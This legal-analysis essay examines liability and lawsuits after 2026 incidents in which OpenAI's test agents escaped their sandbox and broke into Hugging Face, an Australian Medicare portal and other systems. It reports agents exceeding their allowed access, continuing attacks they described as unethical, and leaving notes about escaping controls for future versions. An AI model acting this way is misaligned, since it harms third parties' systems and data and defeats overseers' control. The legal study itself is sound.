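Even if Orrin was careless to leave its monitors off, Marlow must show that switching them on would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's estimate helps Marlow, because a day's warning is enough to stop a test. But the staff who received the alert on 27 June let the run continue, so OpenAI might argue that another alert in July would have made no difference.

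A company probably can't escape liability for a missing alarm by showing that it would have carelessly ignored it, and the argument would be an awkward one to make. The reasoning comes from Bolitho v City and Hackney (1997), in which a doctor had failed to come to a sick child and the hospital said she would not have given the necessary treatment anyway. The House of Lords accepted that the hospital would still be liable if withholding the treatment would itself have been negligent.

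Ramakrishnan notes that American courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. He cites Zuchowicz v. United States (1998), in which a patient became fatally ill after taking an overdose her doctors had mistakenly prescribed. The court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may conclude that the act caused it.

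Marlow might not have enough evidence to say what Orrin did wrong. Courts can sometimes infer carelessness from the accident itself, as an English court did in 1863 after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior applies this idea to a self-driving car that runs a red light, saying a court could find fault without examining the car's data. A break-in by an agent is less clear evidence of carelessness, because an agent might also escape from a careful company through an unknown flaw. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed "malfunction doctrine", Marlow could still get a jury trial based on the model's behavior alone, if that behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong.

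### When the victim or a software vendor had a security flaw

Orrin may say that Marlow should have had better security. In most American states and in England, a court can reduce a careless victim's compensation in proportion to its share of the blame. In a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, a victim who was at all careless may get nothing.

A victim can have a security flaw without having been careless. OpenAI says that the two main flaws its agents exploited at Hugging Face, like those in its own sandbox, were previously unknown. It can hardly argue that unknown flaws excuse OpenAI but count against Hugging Face. Carelessness is easier to argue against someone who left a password in a public file or, like the customer at Modal, left an application open to the whole internet. Users had exposed the 14 Hugging Face tokens, but their carelessness isn't necessarily Hugging Face's.

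Courts generally don't let people who intentionally harm others blame the victim's carelessness, but Orrin can raise this defence because nobody at Orrin meant any harm. Marlow might therefore recover less from Orrin, which lost control of its agent, than from a hacker who exploited the same carelessness, assuming the hacker could be found and had money.

The software vendor, JFrog, could also be blamed. OpenAI's package server ran JFrog's product Artifactory. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, but the agents reached the internet two days later through a different flaw, which JFrog had no chance to fix first. A claimant would have to show that JFrog was careless in not finding that flaw sooner, which is difficult with complex software. JFrog could also argue that OpenAI had placed Artifactory between hacking agents and the internet, a more demanding use than distributing software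 packages.

Suppose a court puts Marlow's loss at $1 million and divides the blame among Orrin (50%), the vendor (30%) and Marlow (20%). Marlow can recover $800,000 at most. In some states it would have to collect $500,000 from Orrin and $300,000 from the vendor. California lets victims collect all their recoverable economic losses from any one defendant, so Marlow could collect the $800,000 from Orrin, which could then seek the vendor's share from the vendor. This rule helps victims who can identify the provider but can't identify everyone else who contributed to the loss.

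### Civil claims for hacking and interference

The CFAA lets victims sue and prosecutors bring charges. Most victims must show at least $5,000 in losses within a year, unless the intrusion caused certain other harms, such as physical injury or a threat to public safety. Losses include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage and any revenue lost because a service was down (Alston & Bird give a similar list). A victim like Hugging Face, which rebuilt servers and hired forensic specialists, would easily pass the threshold. The CFAA also has no general bar on recovering purely financial losses.

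A victim can sue under the CFAA only if the defendant violated it, which is difficult to prove because the offences that fit these attacks require intentional access. The lower standard of proof in civil cases makes intent easier to prove when there is some evidence of it, but carelessness is still not enough. California's computer crime law requires no minimum loss, but its hacking offences also require the defendant to have acted knowingly.

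The CFAA also excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software. That would protect JFrog. It might also protect Orrin if Marlow's complaint is that Orrin built an insecure sandbox or an unsafe model. Marlow could answer that it is suing over the intrusion, not the design, but it would then again have to prove that somebody intended the intrusion.

An older claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's belongings, such as scratching a person's car with a key, the example Weil gives in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). American courts have applied it to computers, with limits. In 2003, California's Supreme Court held that a former Intel employee did not commit trespass by sending critical emails to as many as 35,000 of its staff, because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. Agents that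 take over servers interfere more than those emails did. But the claim normally requires intentional interference, so Marlow would run into the same problem as under the CFAA.

English law leaves slightly more room. A UK Human Rights Blog post discusses a 2026 judgment that held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for putting spyware on a critic's phones. That intrusion was deliberate, and the post's author knows of no case about accidental access to a database. In National Coal Board v Evans (1951), contractors who hit a buried cable were not liable because they had no way of knowing it was there. The court relied on their lack of fault, so a careless intruder might be liable, but the claim would then depend on much the same evidence as negligence.

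### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Some activities are so dangerous that the law makes people pay for the harm however careful they were. In English law, this rule began with Rylands v Fletcher (1868). A mill owner built a reservoir above some old mine shafts, and the water burst through into a neighbour's mine. He was liable although he hadn't known that the shafts led there. English courts have since narrowed the rule to escapes from land and require the type of harm to be foreseeable. According to UK Human Rights Blog, a court might extend the rule to an escaped agent because it is "likely to do mischief if it escapes", but this is unlikely while negligence can deal with most incidents.

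In the US, the usual examples of strict liability are blasting and keeping wild animals. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful.

Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in this category. People expect compensation if rubble from a blast hits them or a neighbour's tiger bites them, whatever precautions the neighbour took, and he sees no reason to treat AI developers differently. He also argues on economic grounds that a developer who profits from a powerful model while strangers bear part of the risk will take too many risks unless it has to pay for them. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance from the moment they start using a model internally, a requirement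 that would have covered the July test.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case from the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody knows how to make perfect guardrails, so agents can get past them, much as debris from a careful blast can land somewhere unexpected. Strict liability would also spare juries from deciding what counts as a reasonable sandbox. Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to physical harm and not to financial loss or stolen data. This is a serious problem for Marlow, which would not have to prove carelessness under strict liability but would still have to show that the doctrine covers its kind of loss.

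Courts have also refused to apply strict liability where ordinary care would have been enough. In Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The appeals court left the railway to sue in negligence, because proper maintenance could have prevented the leak. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that says no amount of care could have contained its agents strengthens the case for strict liability, while one that says better monitoring would have caught them, as OpenAI does, strengthens the case for negligence.

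Ramakrishnan's objections are more about incentives. A developer doesn't receive all the benefits of its work, so making it pay for all the harm might discourage useful activity, including safety tests. He also worries about harm too large for a company to pay for. Suppose Orrin has only $50 million, an escape would cause $1 billion in harm, and an $800,000 precaution would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the precaution would reduce Orrin's expected payment from $1 million to $500,000, saving less than it costs. Under negligence, it could free Orrin from liability and save the full $1 million, so the more lenient rule gives Orrin a stronger reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance, as Weil proposes, would weaken this objection if the cover was large enough and the insurer charged careless companies more.

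In October, after further incidents, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reported growing support for the idea. Kahn cautions that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last two concerns have little to do with a provider's own tests, which involve neither a release nor a customer. A rule limited to tests in which a company sets a model to hack with reduced safeguards would avoid those two concerns, and such tests resemble blasting more than AI development in general does. Legislators could make that rule cover financial loss. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of US senators wants AI companies to face both civil and criminal liability, partly to make them do more against attacks by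 rogue agents.

The two professors also disagree about how much any liability rule can achieve. Ramakrishnan fears that the threat of lawsuits will discourage companies from investigating and disclosing what their models do, and wants regulators or independent experts to check them in advance. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until such regulation arrives. Regulation might have prevented the break-in, but only a liability rule would compensate a victim like Marlow.

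### A model that was never sold

Product liability is another form of strict liability, though some of its rules are close to negligence. In the US, it applies to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, but in a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product.

That question may not matter when a provider runs the agent itself. Ramakrishnan argues that a model a company only uses internally falls outside product liability because nobody has sold or distributed it. In his example, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on message boards. If the model encouraged a deluded person to attack a relative, the relative could sue in negligence but not in product liability. Courts have extended product liability to companies that rent out goods, but those companies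 still supplied the goods to someone.

OpenAI's test also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company does sell, so a claimant could argue that the model is a product. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own run, with different safeguards from the version customers use. Selling one copy of a model does not obviously make the company a seller when it runs another copy itself. The case would be different if a customer's agent had caused the harm.

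The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not apply to the attacks of summer 2026. For later attacks, "put into service" may matter because it can cover a product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody has sold the product. The Directive might therefore cover an unreleased agent that a provider used to run its business in Europe, but probably not one used in a hacking test on American computers.

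Marlow could not use the directive in any case, because it compensates people, not companies. Even a person whose private files were on the hacked server might not be compensated, because the directive covers the destruction or corruption of personal files but not copying alone. Where the directive does apply, it helps claimants because companies must disclose relevant evidence, and courts can presume a defect if they refuse. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 is narrower because its definition of a product leaves out software.

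In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for rules that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims by businesses. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for legislation after the year's incidents, some of which involved harm during testing. For now, a European victim has to rely on national law, which can differ widely between countries. The French civil code makes people pay for damage they cause through their own fault and has no general exclusion for financial loss. If Marlow were in Lyon, it would still have to prove that Orrin was careless, but it could claim its investigators' bills without calling them property damage.

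## The lawsuits and government investigations against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack. The state of California sued in the same court on 16 November. These were the cases that tested the law that autumn, although Hugging Face is the obvious company to sue OpenAI over the attack.

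The two complaints give only one side's account, but they overlap heavily with what OpenAI and outside investigators had already published, so the parties may agree on most of what the agents did. They disagree much more about what people at OpenAI knew and what the company told the public.

| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the hacking test without its usual filters | LASST | OpenAI admits it |
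| About 700 agents took part in the attack | LASST | Outside investigators found it in OpenAI's records |
| Some agents reasoned that the attack was unethical | LASST | Outside investigators found it, and OpenAI published examples |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | California | OpenAI told the state so, according to the complaint |
| Agents reached employee records at other organisations | California | Alleged |
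| People at OpenAI knew about the access or deliberately avoided finding out | LASST | Alleged |
| OpenAI misled the public about its testing | California | Alleged |

### How a nonprofit can enforce a hacking law

LASST says OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. Prosecutors can enforce that law, and victims can sue under it, but only if they own or lease the computers or data involved. LASST did not own any of the computers or data that the agents accessed.

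LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. California courts treat a practice that breaks almost any other law as "unlawful", even if the plaintiff could not have sued under that other law. If OpenAI's testing violated the hacking law, LASST can in principle use the UCL to stop it.

First, LASST has to show that it is entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's claim that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public, and reports that LASST gave three such briefings.

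That may be enough in California. In California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that staff time can count as lost money if a group spends it responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, and not on preparing a lawsuit. The doctors' group in that case had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. Federal courts are stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a group can't gain the right to sue by spending money on research and advocacy against something it opposes.

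OpenAI could argue that LASST briefs people on dangerous technology anyway, and that the attack on Hugging Face didn't threaten LASST's mission. The timing of the briefings also matters, because a briefing in August looks like a response to the attack, while one shortly before the complaint could look like preparation for filing it.

### Proving that OpenAI knew

The complaint accuses OpenAI of entering Hugging Face's computers, taking or using data, and introducing a "computer contaminant", which under California law includes viruses and other code written to damage or extract information without the owner's permission. Most of this is easy to prove from OpenAI's report. Hugging Face hadn't given permission, the agents copied private code, and they uploaded a dataset that made a server reveal credentials.

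But the law applies only to someone who acts "knowingly". Under California law, defendants must know the facts that make their conduct an offence, but they don't have to know that it is illegal. Here, those facts seem to be that they are accessing someone else's computer, or causing something else to access it.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the argument as a claim that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were "running amok". The events of June and early July partly support this, because staff knew that agents had misused the package server. But staff could have known that agents were loose in OpenAI's network without knowing that they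 were entering Hugging Face's, which OpenAI says it learned only after the attack was over.

LASST could instead rely on what the agents knew, since some wrote that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". That is hard to combine with treating the agents as OpenAI's tools, which makes their access OpenAI's access, because tools have no knowledge. To attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, a court would have to treat them more like employees, and no settled rule allows that.

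LASST also cites AB 316, the California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the complaint as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". AB 316 helps LASST against one likely defence but doesn't prove knowledge. The law also covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", which here is a nonprofit that lost staff time. OpenAI may argue that this loss resulted from LASST's own decision to hold briefings.

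The "unfair" part of the UCL may suit LASST better, because it doesn't require a violation of the hacking law or proof that anyone knew about the access. According to Lotz, LASST argues that OpenAI unfairly makes outsiders bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. The complaint alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence a leadership priority. In LASST's view, OpenAI was asking others to pay for protection against a danger it helped create.

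California courts disagree about what counts as unfair. Some weigh the harm of a practice against its usefulness, which would let OpenAI argue that hacking tests make its products safer. Others require the practice to conflict with a policy found in existing law. LASST could cite the hacking law as the source of that policy even if it can't prove a violation.

### An injunction but no damages

LASST is asking for attorneys' fees but not damages, which the UCL doesn't allow. Private plaintiffs can get only a court order to stop the practice or the return of money the defendant took from them, and OpenAI took no money from LASST.

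Hugging Face suffered the larger losses. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called the company "the obvious potential plaintiff" in a *WIRED* interview quoted in Bot Mutiny, and said there were "structural reasons" why it had not acted. Whitmer also told Lotz that he hoped an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI.

The order LASST requests might not do that. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. If another group of agents escaped unnoticed, OpenAI could say that it didn't know about the access and had therefore obeyed the order. The hacking law also already forbids such access, and courts are wary of orders that merely repeat the law, because they don't tell a defendant what to change. An order to monitor every hacking test, or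 to keep such tests off any network with a route to the internet, would be easier to enforce.

LASST must also show that the problem is likely to recur, because an injunction is meant to prevent future harm. That is why the complaint lists the attacks on RubyGems and Australian government websites. OpenAI can answer that it has expanded its monitoring and sandbox protections since July.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". That seems too strong as a legal prediction, because a recent decision by the state's highest court supports LASST's right to sue, and the unfairness claim does not require proof of knowledge. The claim that OpenAI violated the hacking law is considerably weaker.

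### California's nuisance claim

Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) by misleading people about its testing, and of creating a public nuisance. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show that the state lost money to sue under the UCL, because the law lets public prosecutors sue on the public's behalf.

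A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safe streets or clean air. Typical cases in medieval England involved people who blocked a road or fouled a river. California's definition covers anything that harms health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property, if it affects a whole neighbourhood or a considerable number of people. A government that wins its case can get a court order requiring the defendant to "abate" the nuisance, which means removing the danger or paying for its removal.

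The nuisance claim needs no human attacker because a nuisance is usually a harmful condition, and the court looks for whoever created it or helped to. If a factory's waste poisons a river, the state doesn't have to find the worker who opened the valve. California can likewise argue that OpenAI created a danger by running powerful hacking agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary", as Bonta put it (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The state doesn't have to show that an engineer chose Hugging Face as a target, or which of the 700 agents did what.

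People v. ConAgra (2017), a case about lead paint, helps California. A state appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies whose businesses had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The plaintiffs didn't have to prove whose paint was on a particular wall, which nobody could determine. They had to prove that the companies knew the paint was dangerous, but not that the companies knew which children it would poison. By analogy, California would have to show that OpenAI knew its tests endangered outsiders. The warnings of May and June are much better evidence of that than of OpenAI knowing that Hugging Face in particular was at risk.

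OpenAI could raise some good objections. Those most clearly harmed in July were a company and some of its users, and a private loss doesn't become a public nuisance just because the victim is well known. Bonta replies, in a statement that Stanciuc quotes, that OpenAI increased cybersecurity risks and so threatened "the safety, health, and well-being of society". That describes a danger to the public more than an injury the public has already suffered. Courts can act against a nuisance before it causes harm, but they want good evidence that the harm is coming.

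Some judges also think that governments have stretched nuisance law too far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. The court said that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product, and that such policy problems belonged to the legislature. OpenAI could also argue that AI safety belongs to the legislature. The lawful-product argument fits less well, because the state's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests, which is more like a factory disposing of waste than a company selling a drug.

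### More than 80 losses of control

According to Stanciuc, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. If the complaint describes this accurately, the figure is OpenAI's own admission, but the public knows it only through the state.

News reports differ on what the figure of 80 refers to. *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites the *Guardian* as reporting that Bonta referred to 80 known incidents involving "loss of control", but notes that the newspaper didn't explain what they were. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) describes more than 80 escapes from containment, along with unauthorised cyberattacks.

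These incidents could be very different. An agent that takes over a server inside OpenAI is out of control but hasn't necessarily reached the internet, and one that reaches the internet may only read public pages. The complaint's examples include incidents involving RubyGems, the German wiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. They also include incidents in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems, among them the one that stores its passwords and keys. The figure therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents attacked 80 victims. But one incident can have many victims, and the state says OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents allegedly reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

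The date OpenAI learned of each incident may matter more than the number of incidents. Thirty losses of control that OpenAI knew about before July would be strong evidence that it understood the danger. If it discovered most of them later, when it searched its old records, they would be better evidence of how well its monitoring worked than of what it knew.

The lawsuit could settle this. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and according to the complaint, the company responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal records, question employees under oath and ask a judge to enforce its requests. Its lawyers can also ask who launched or approved the July run, which the outside investigators did not set out to learn. The public may still not see the answer, because judges often let companies keep sensitive records confidential.

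### Misleading statements and the size of the penalties

Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. This may be the easiest part of the case to win, if the state can identify the right statements. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a statement is "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public. The state needn't prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money by believing the statement.

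A claim could be based on OpenAI's description of its test environment as "isolated", which other attorneys general have already questioned, or on its first announcement, which readers could easily take to mean that OpenAI itself had detected the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that both statements were accurate or that they were honest mistakes. Accuracy would be the better defence under the UCL.

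OpenAI could also argue that its statements were part of a public debate about AI safety, which the US Constitution protects more strongly than advertising. Nike made a similar argument after an activist accused it of making false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), California's Supreme Court held that a company's factual statements about its own operations could count as commercial speech, even in press releases and letters. OpenAI's statements about its tests are comparable, though their link to sales may be weaker.

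The state wants an injunction, abatement, the surrender of gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation. With that figure, the total depends almost entirely on what counts as one violation:

| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each person who saw a misleading statement (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

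Judges can set a lower amount per violation and could reject all of these methods of counting. But in 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, in a case where the trial judge counted individual misleading communications. The claim about statements could therefore cost OpenAI far more than the attack itself.

The gains OpenAI could have to surrender are harder to estimate. The July attack itself brought in no revenue, but if customers paid for ChatGPT because they believed false claims about safety, the state could try to link some of those payments to the claims.

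### OpenAI's complaint that California singles it out

Bonta blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth", according to the *Guardian*, which Bot Mutiny quotes. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all major AI laboratories have recognised.

It would be a weak legal defence for OpenAI to argue that other companies' models have behaved similarly, because a government can sue one company without suing others that did the same. Anthropic's models did break into other organisations' systems during Anthropic's own tests, and models from both companies misbehaved in a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The argument might even hurt OpenAI, because a danger that every major laboratory had identified is hard to call unforeseeable. For the argument to help, OpenAI would have to show that its precautions were as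 good as its competitors' and that a company could reasonably have thought them enough.

OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business was tied to an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to KQED. That might explain why he watches OpenAI more closely than its competitors, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the July test was safe.

### Other states, the federal government and Australia

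Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI before either lawsuit over Hugging Face. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that they objected to the missing filters and to notes about escaping OpenAI's controls, which the agent had reportedly left for future versions of itself. The letter puts OpenAI on notice but can't force it to hand over documents. Attorneys general who dislike the reply to such a letter can issue subpoenas, as Bonta did.

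The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was only testing that model internally. The difference could matter in a product liability claim.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its complaint also alleges public nuisance, but over ChatGPT's effects on its users. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence, strict liability and deceptive trade practices among the ten counts. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable, which California's nuisance theory doesn't require.

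On 28 September, Florida also asked for a temporary injunction on model development. Lotz describes this as an attempt to halt OpenAI's development of its technology for now, while Bot Mutiny, citing *WIRED*, says the order would block only development without independent oversight. A criminal investigation that Florida opened in April concerns a mass shooting whose alleged gunman had used ChatGPT, and is unrelated to escaped agents.

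The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC's main power here covers unfair or deceptive business practices, much like California's UCL. The agency could act against a misleading claim about a sandbox without deciding whether anyone had committed a hacking offence.

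Australia's government set up a task force after learning that OpenAI's agents had got into its websites. Bot Mutiny reports that one agent also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A task force can establish which systems the agents entered and advise on what to do next, but any criminal case would be separate. The task force's most useful finding for a prosecutor would be whether the agents got past a login or other access control.

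### When a company's attack becomes a state's

An intrusion into a government's systems from abroad can also raise the question of whether another country is responsible. Schneier, the security expert who compared the July attack to the Morris worm, imagines a Chinese company's model doing to Americans what OpenAI's agents did. China would not be responsible merely because the company was Chinese. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a company's act counts as a state's if the company was exercising governmental powers, if the state instructed, directed or controlled the act, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. The standard for control is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the US was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan contras, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them, because it had not controlled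 the operations in which the abuses took place. A hacking test that no official had ordered would fall well short of that standard, though China could still breach a separate duty if it knew about the attacks and let them continue from its territory. The UK's AI Security Institute is a simpler case because it belongs to a government department. What its staff do in their official roles is Britain's act, even if they exceed their instructions, although a victim's government would still have to show that the act broke international law.

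## Duties to report an incident and tell the victims

Nobody can sue, prosecute or question a provider over an attack until someone connects the attack to it. After most break-ins, investigators can look for the attacker by methods such as following payments or watching for stolen data on sale. An attack by an agent that the provider was running itself leaves few such leads because there is no outside user. If the traffic also passed through other people's machines, the provider may be the only party able to identify the source, and doing so would expose it to a lawsuit from the victim.

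### What silence is worth

American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it. OpenAI's published report already supports much of the account of the Hugging Face attack in the two California lawsuits, so a provider's lawyers have good reason to worry about what the company admits.

Suppose Marlow has a $4 million claim against Orrin that it would certainly win if it knew whom to sue. If Orrin admits to the attack, it loses $4 million. If it stays silent, it pays only if outsiders trace the attack. If the chance of that is 20%, silence costs Orrin $800,000 on average. A fine for staying silent would have to be $16 million for the two choices to cost the same, because Orrin would then face a 20% chance of paying $20 million.

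| Chance that outsiders trace the attack | Average cost of silence with no fine | Fine that makes silence as costly as admission |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.4 million | $36 million |
| 20% | $0.8 million | $16 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 80% | $3.2 million | $1 million |

This leaves out, among other things, that Orrin might win the lawsuit, that its staff might talk to reporters, and that customers might forgive a prompt confession more easily than a cover-up. But it shows how much depends on the chance of being traced, which probably rose in September 2026, when volunteers began searching the open web for agents' traces.

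Providers have disclosed incidents at quite different speeds. Anthropic searched its old tests after OpenAI's admission in July and published what it found within ten days. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

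### Three months in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching Australian medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November.

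| Australian date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre learns of it |
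| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety offices learn of it |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in |
| 29 September | Australians read OpenAI's apology |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) is the source for the report to the Cyber Security Centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites the *Guardian* for the agency's first contact with OpenAI.

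OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in. (Albanese counted from 18 June, which was still the date in America.) OpenAI apparently took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion, and its security team had a record of it for at least 29 days before the email was sent. The *Guardian* reported that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman earlier in September and that Altman did not mention the breach.

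OpenAI explained that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website* (2026). Some checking is reasonable, since a mistaken warning wastes the victim's time. But the five-paragraph email OpenAI eventually sent only named the affected page, described in general terms what the model had done, and offered a briefing. OpenAI could probably have sent most of that in August.

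The email's wording may have added to the delay. It concerned a "security vulnerability", and it reached the inbox where the public reports flaws. OpenAI said that its model had already used the flaw to read internal files and create a small test file on the server, but Services Australia handled the message much as it might handle a tip from the public. Its staff spent the next working days confirming that the flaw existed, and 12 days passed before the agency asked OpenAI anything.

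Albanese told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it had notified the government was unacceptable. He also said that three other government websites "may be impacted" (Reuters, *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website*, 2026) and that investigators would look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government ordered an urgent review that would consider whether to refer the matter to the federal police. The released messages show that some officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

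In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the intrusions and for its response. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. By then, Albanese was describing the company as constructive and open.

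The apology left some doubt about whether the agent was being trained or evaluated. An OpenAI spokesperson had called the run an internal evaluation, but Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the breach happened while OpenAI was training an internal model. OpenAI's post refers to "internal training and evaluation" without saying which of the two led to the Medicare portal. If it was training, the answers the agent obtained could have influenced the model.

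### The reported dispute inside OpenAI

It is also unclear how long OpenAI had known about the German wiki agents. Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) on 4 September, the day the researchers published their findings. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some investigators at OpenAI had wanted a wider inquiry into this kind of activity, and that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted.

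OpenAI denied part of this. A spokesperson told Reuters: "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false." The company also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in its report on that attack.

The denial concerns investigation of "the incident", while Reuters' sources described resistance to a wider inquiry. Both could be true, because lawyers might support a thorough investigation of one attack and still oppose an open-ended search for others. Under American law, a company can usually keep its communications with its lawyers out of court, but not the underlying facts. Even reports that lawyers commission aren't always protected from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, because the bank would have wanted such a report for business reasons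 anyway. A wider inquiry would therefore create more documents that plaintiffs might obtain.

OpenAI's point about the Hugging Face report is fair, but it doesn't explain why the company published nothing separate about the wiki. Some of its staff may also have known well before August, since OpenAI-related addresses visited the wiki in June. OpenAI could have sent the wiki's moderator a short message before finishing an investigation.

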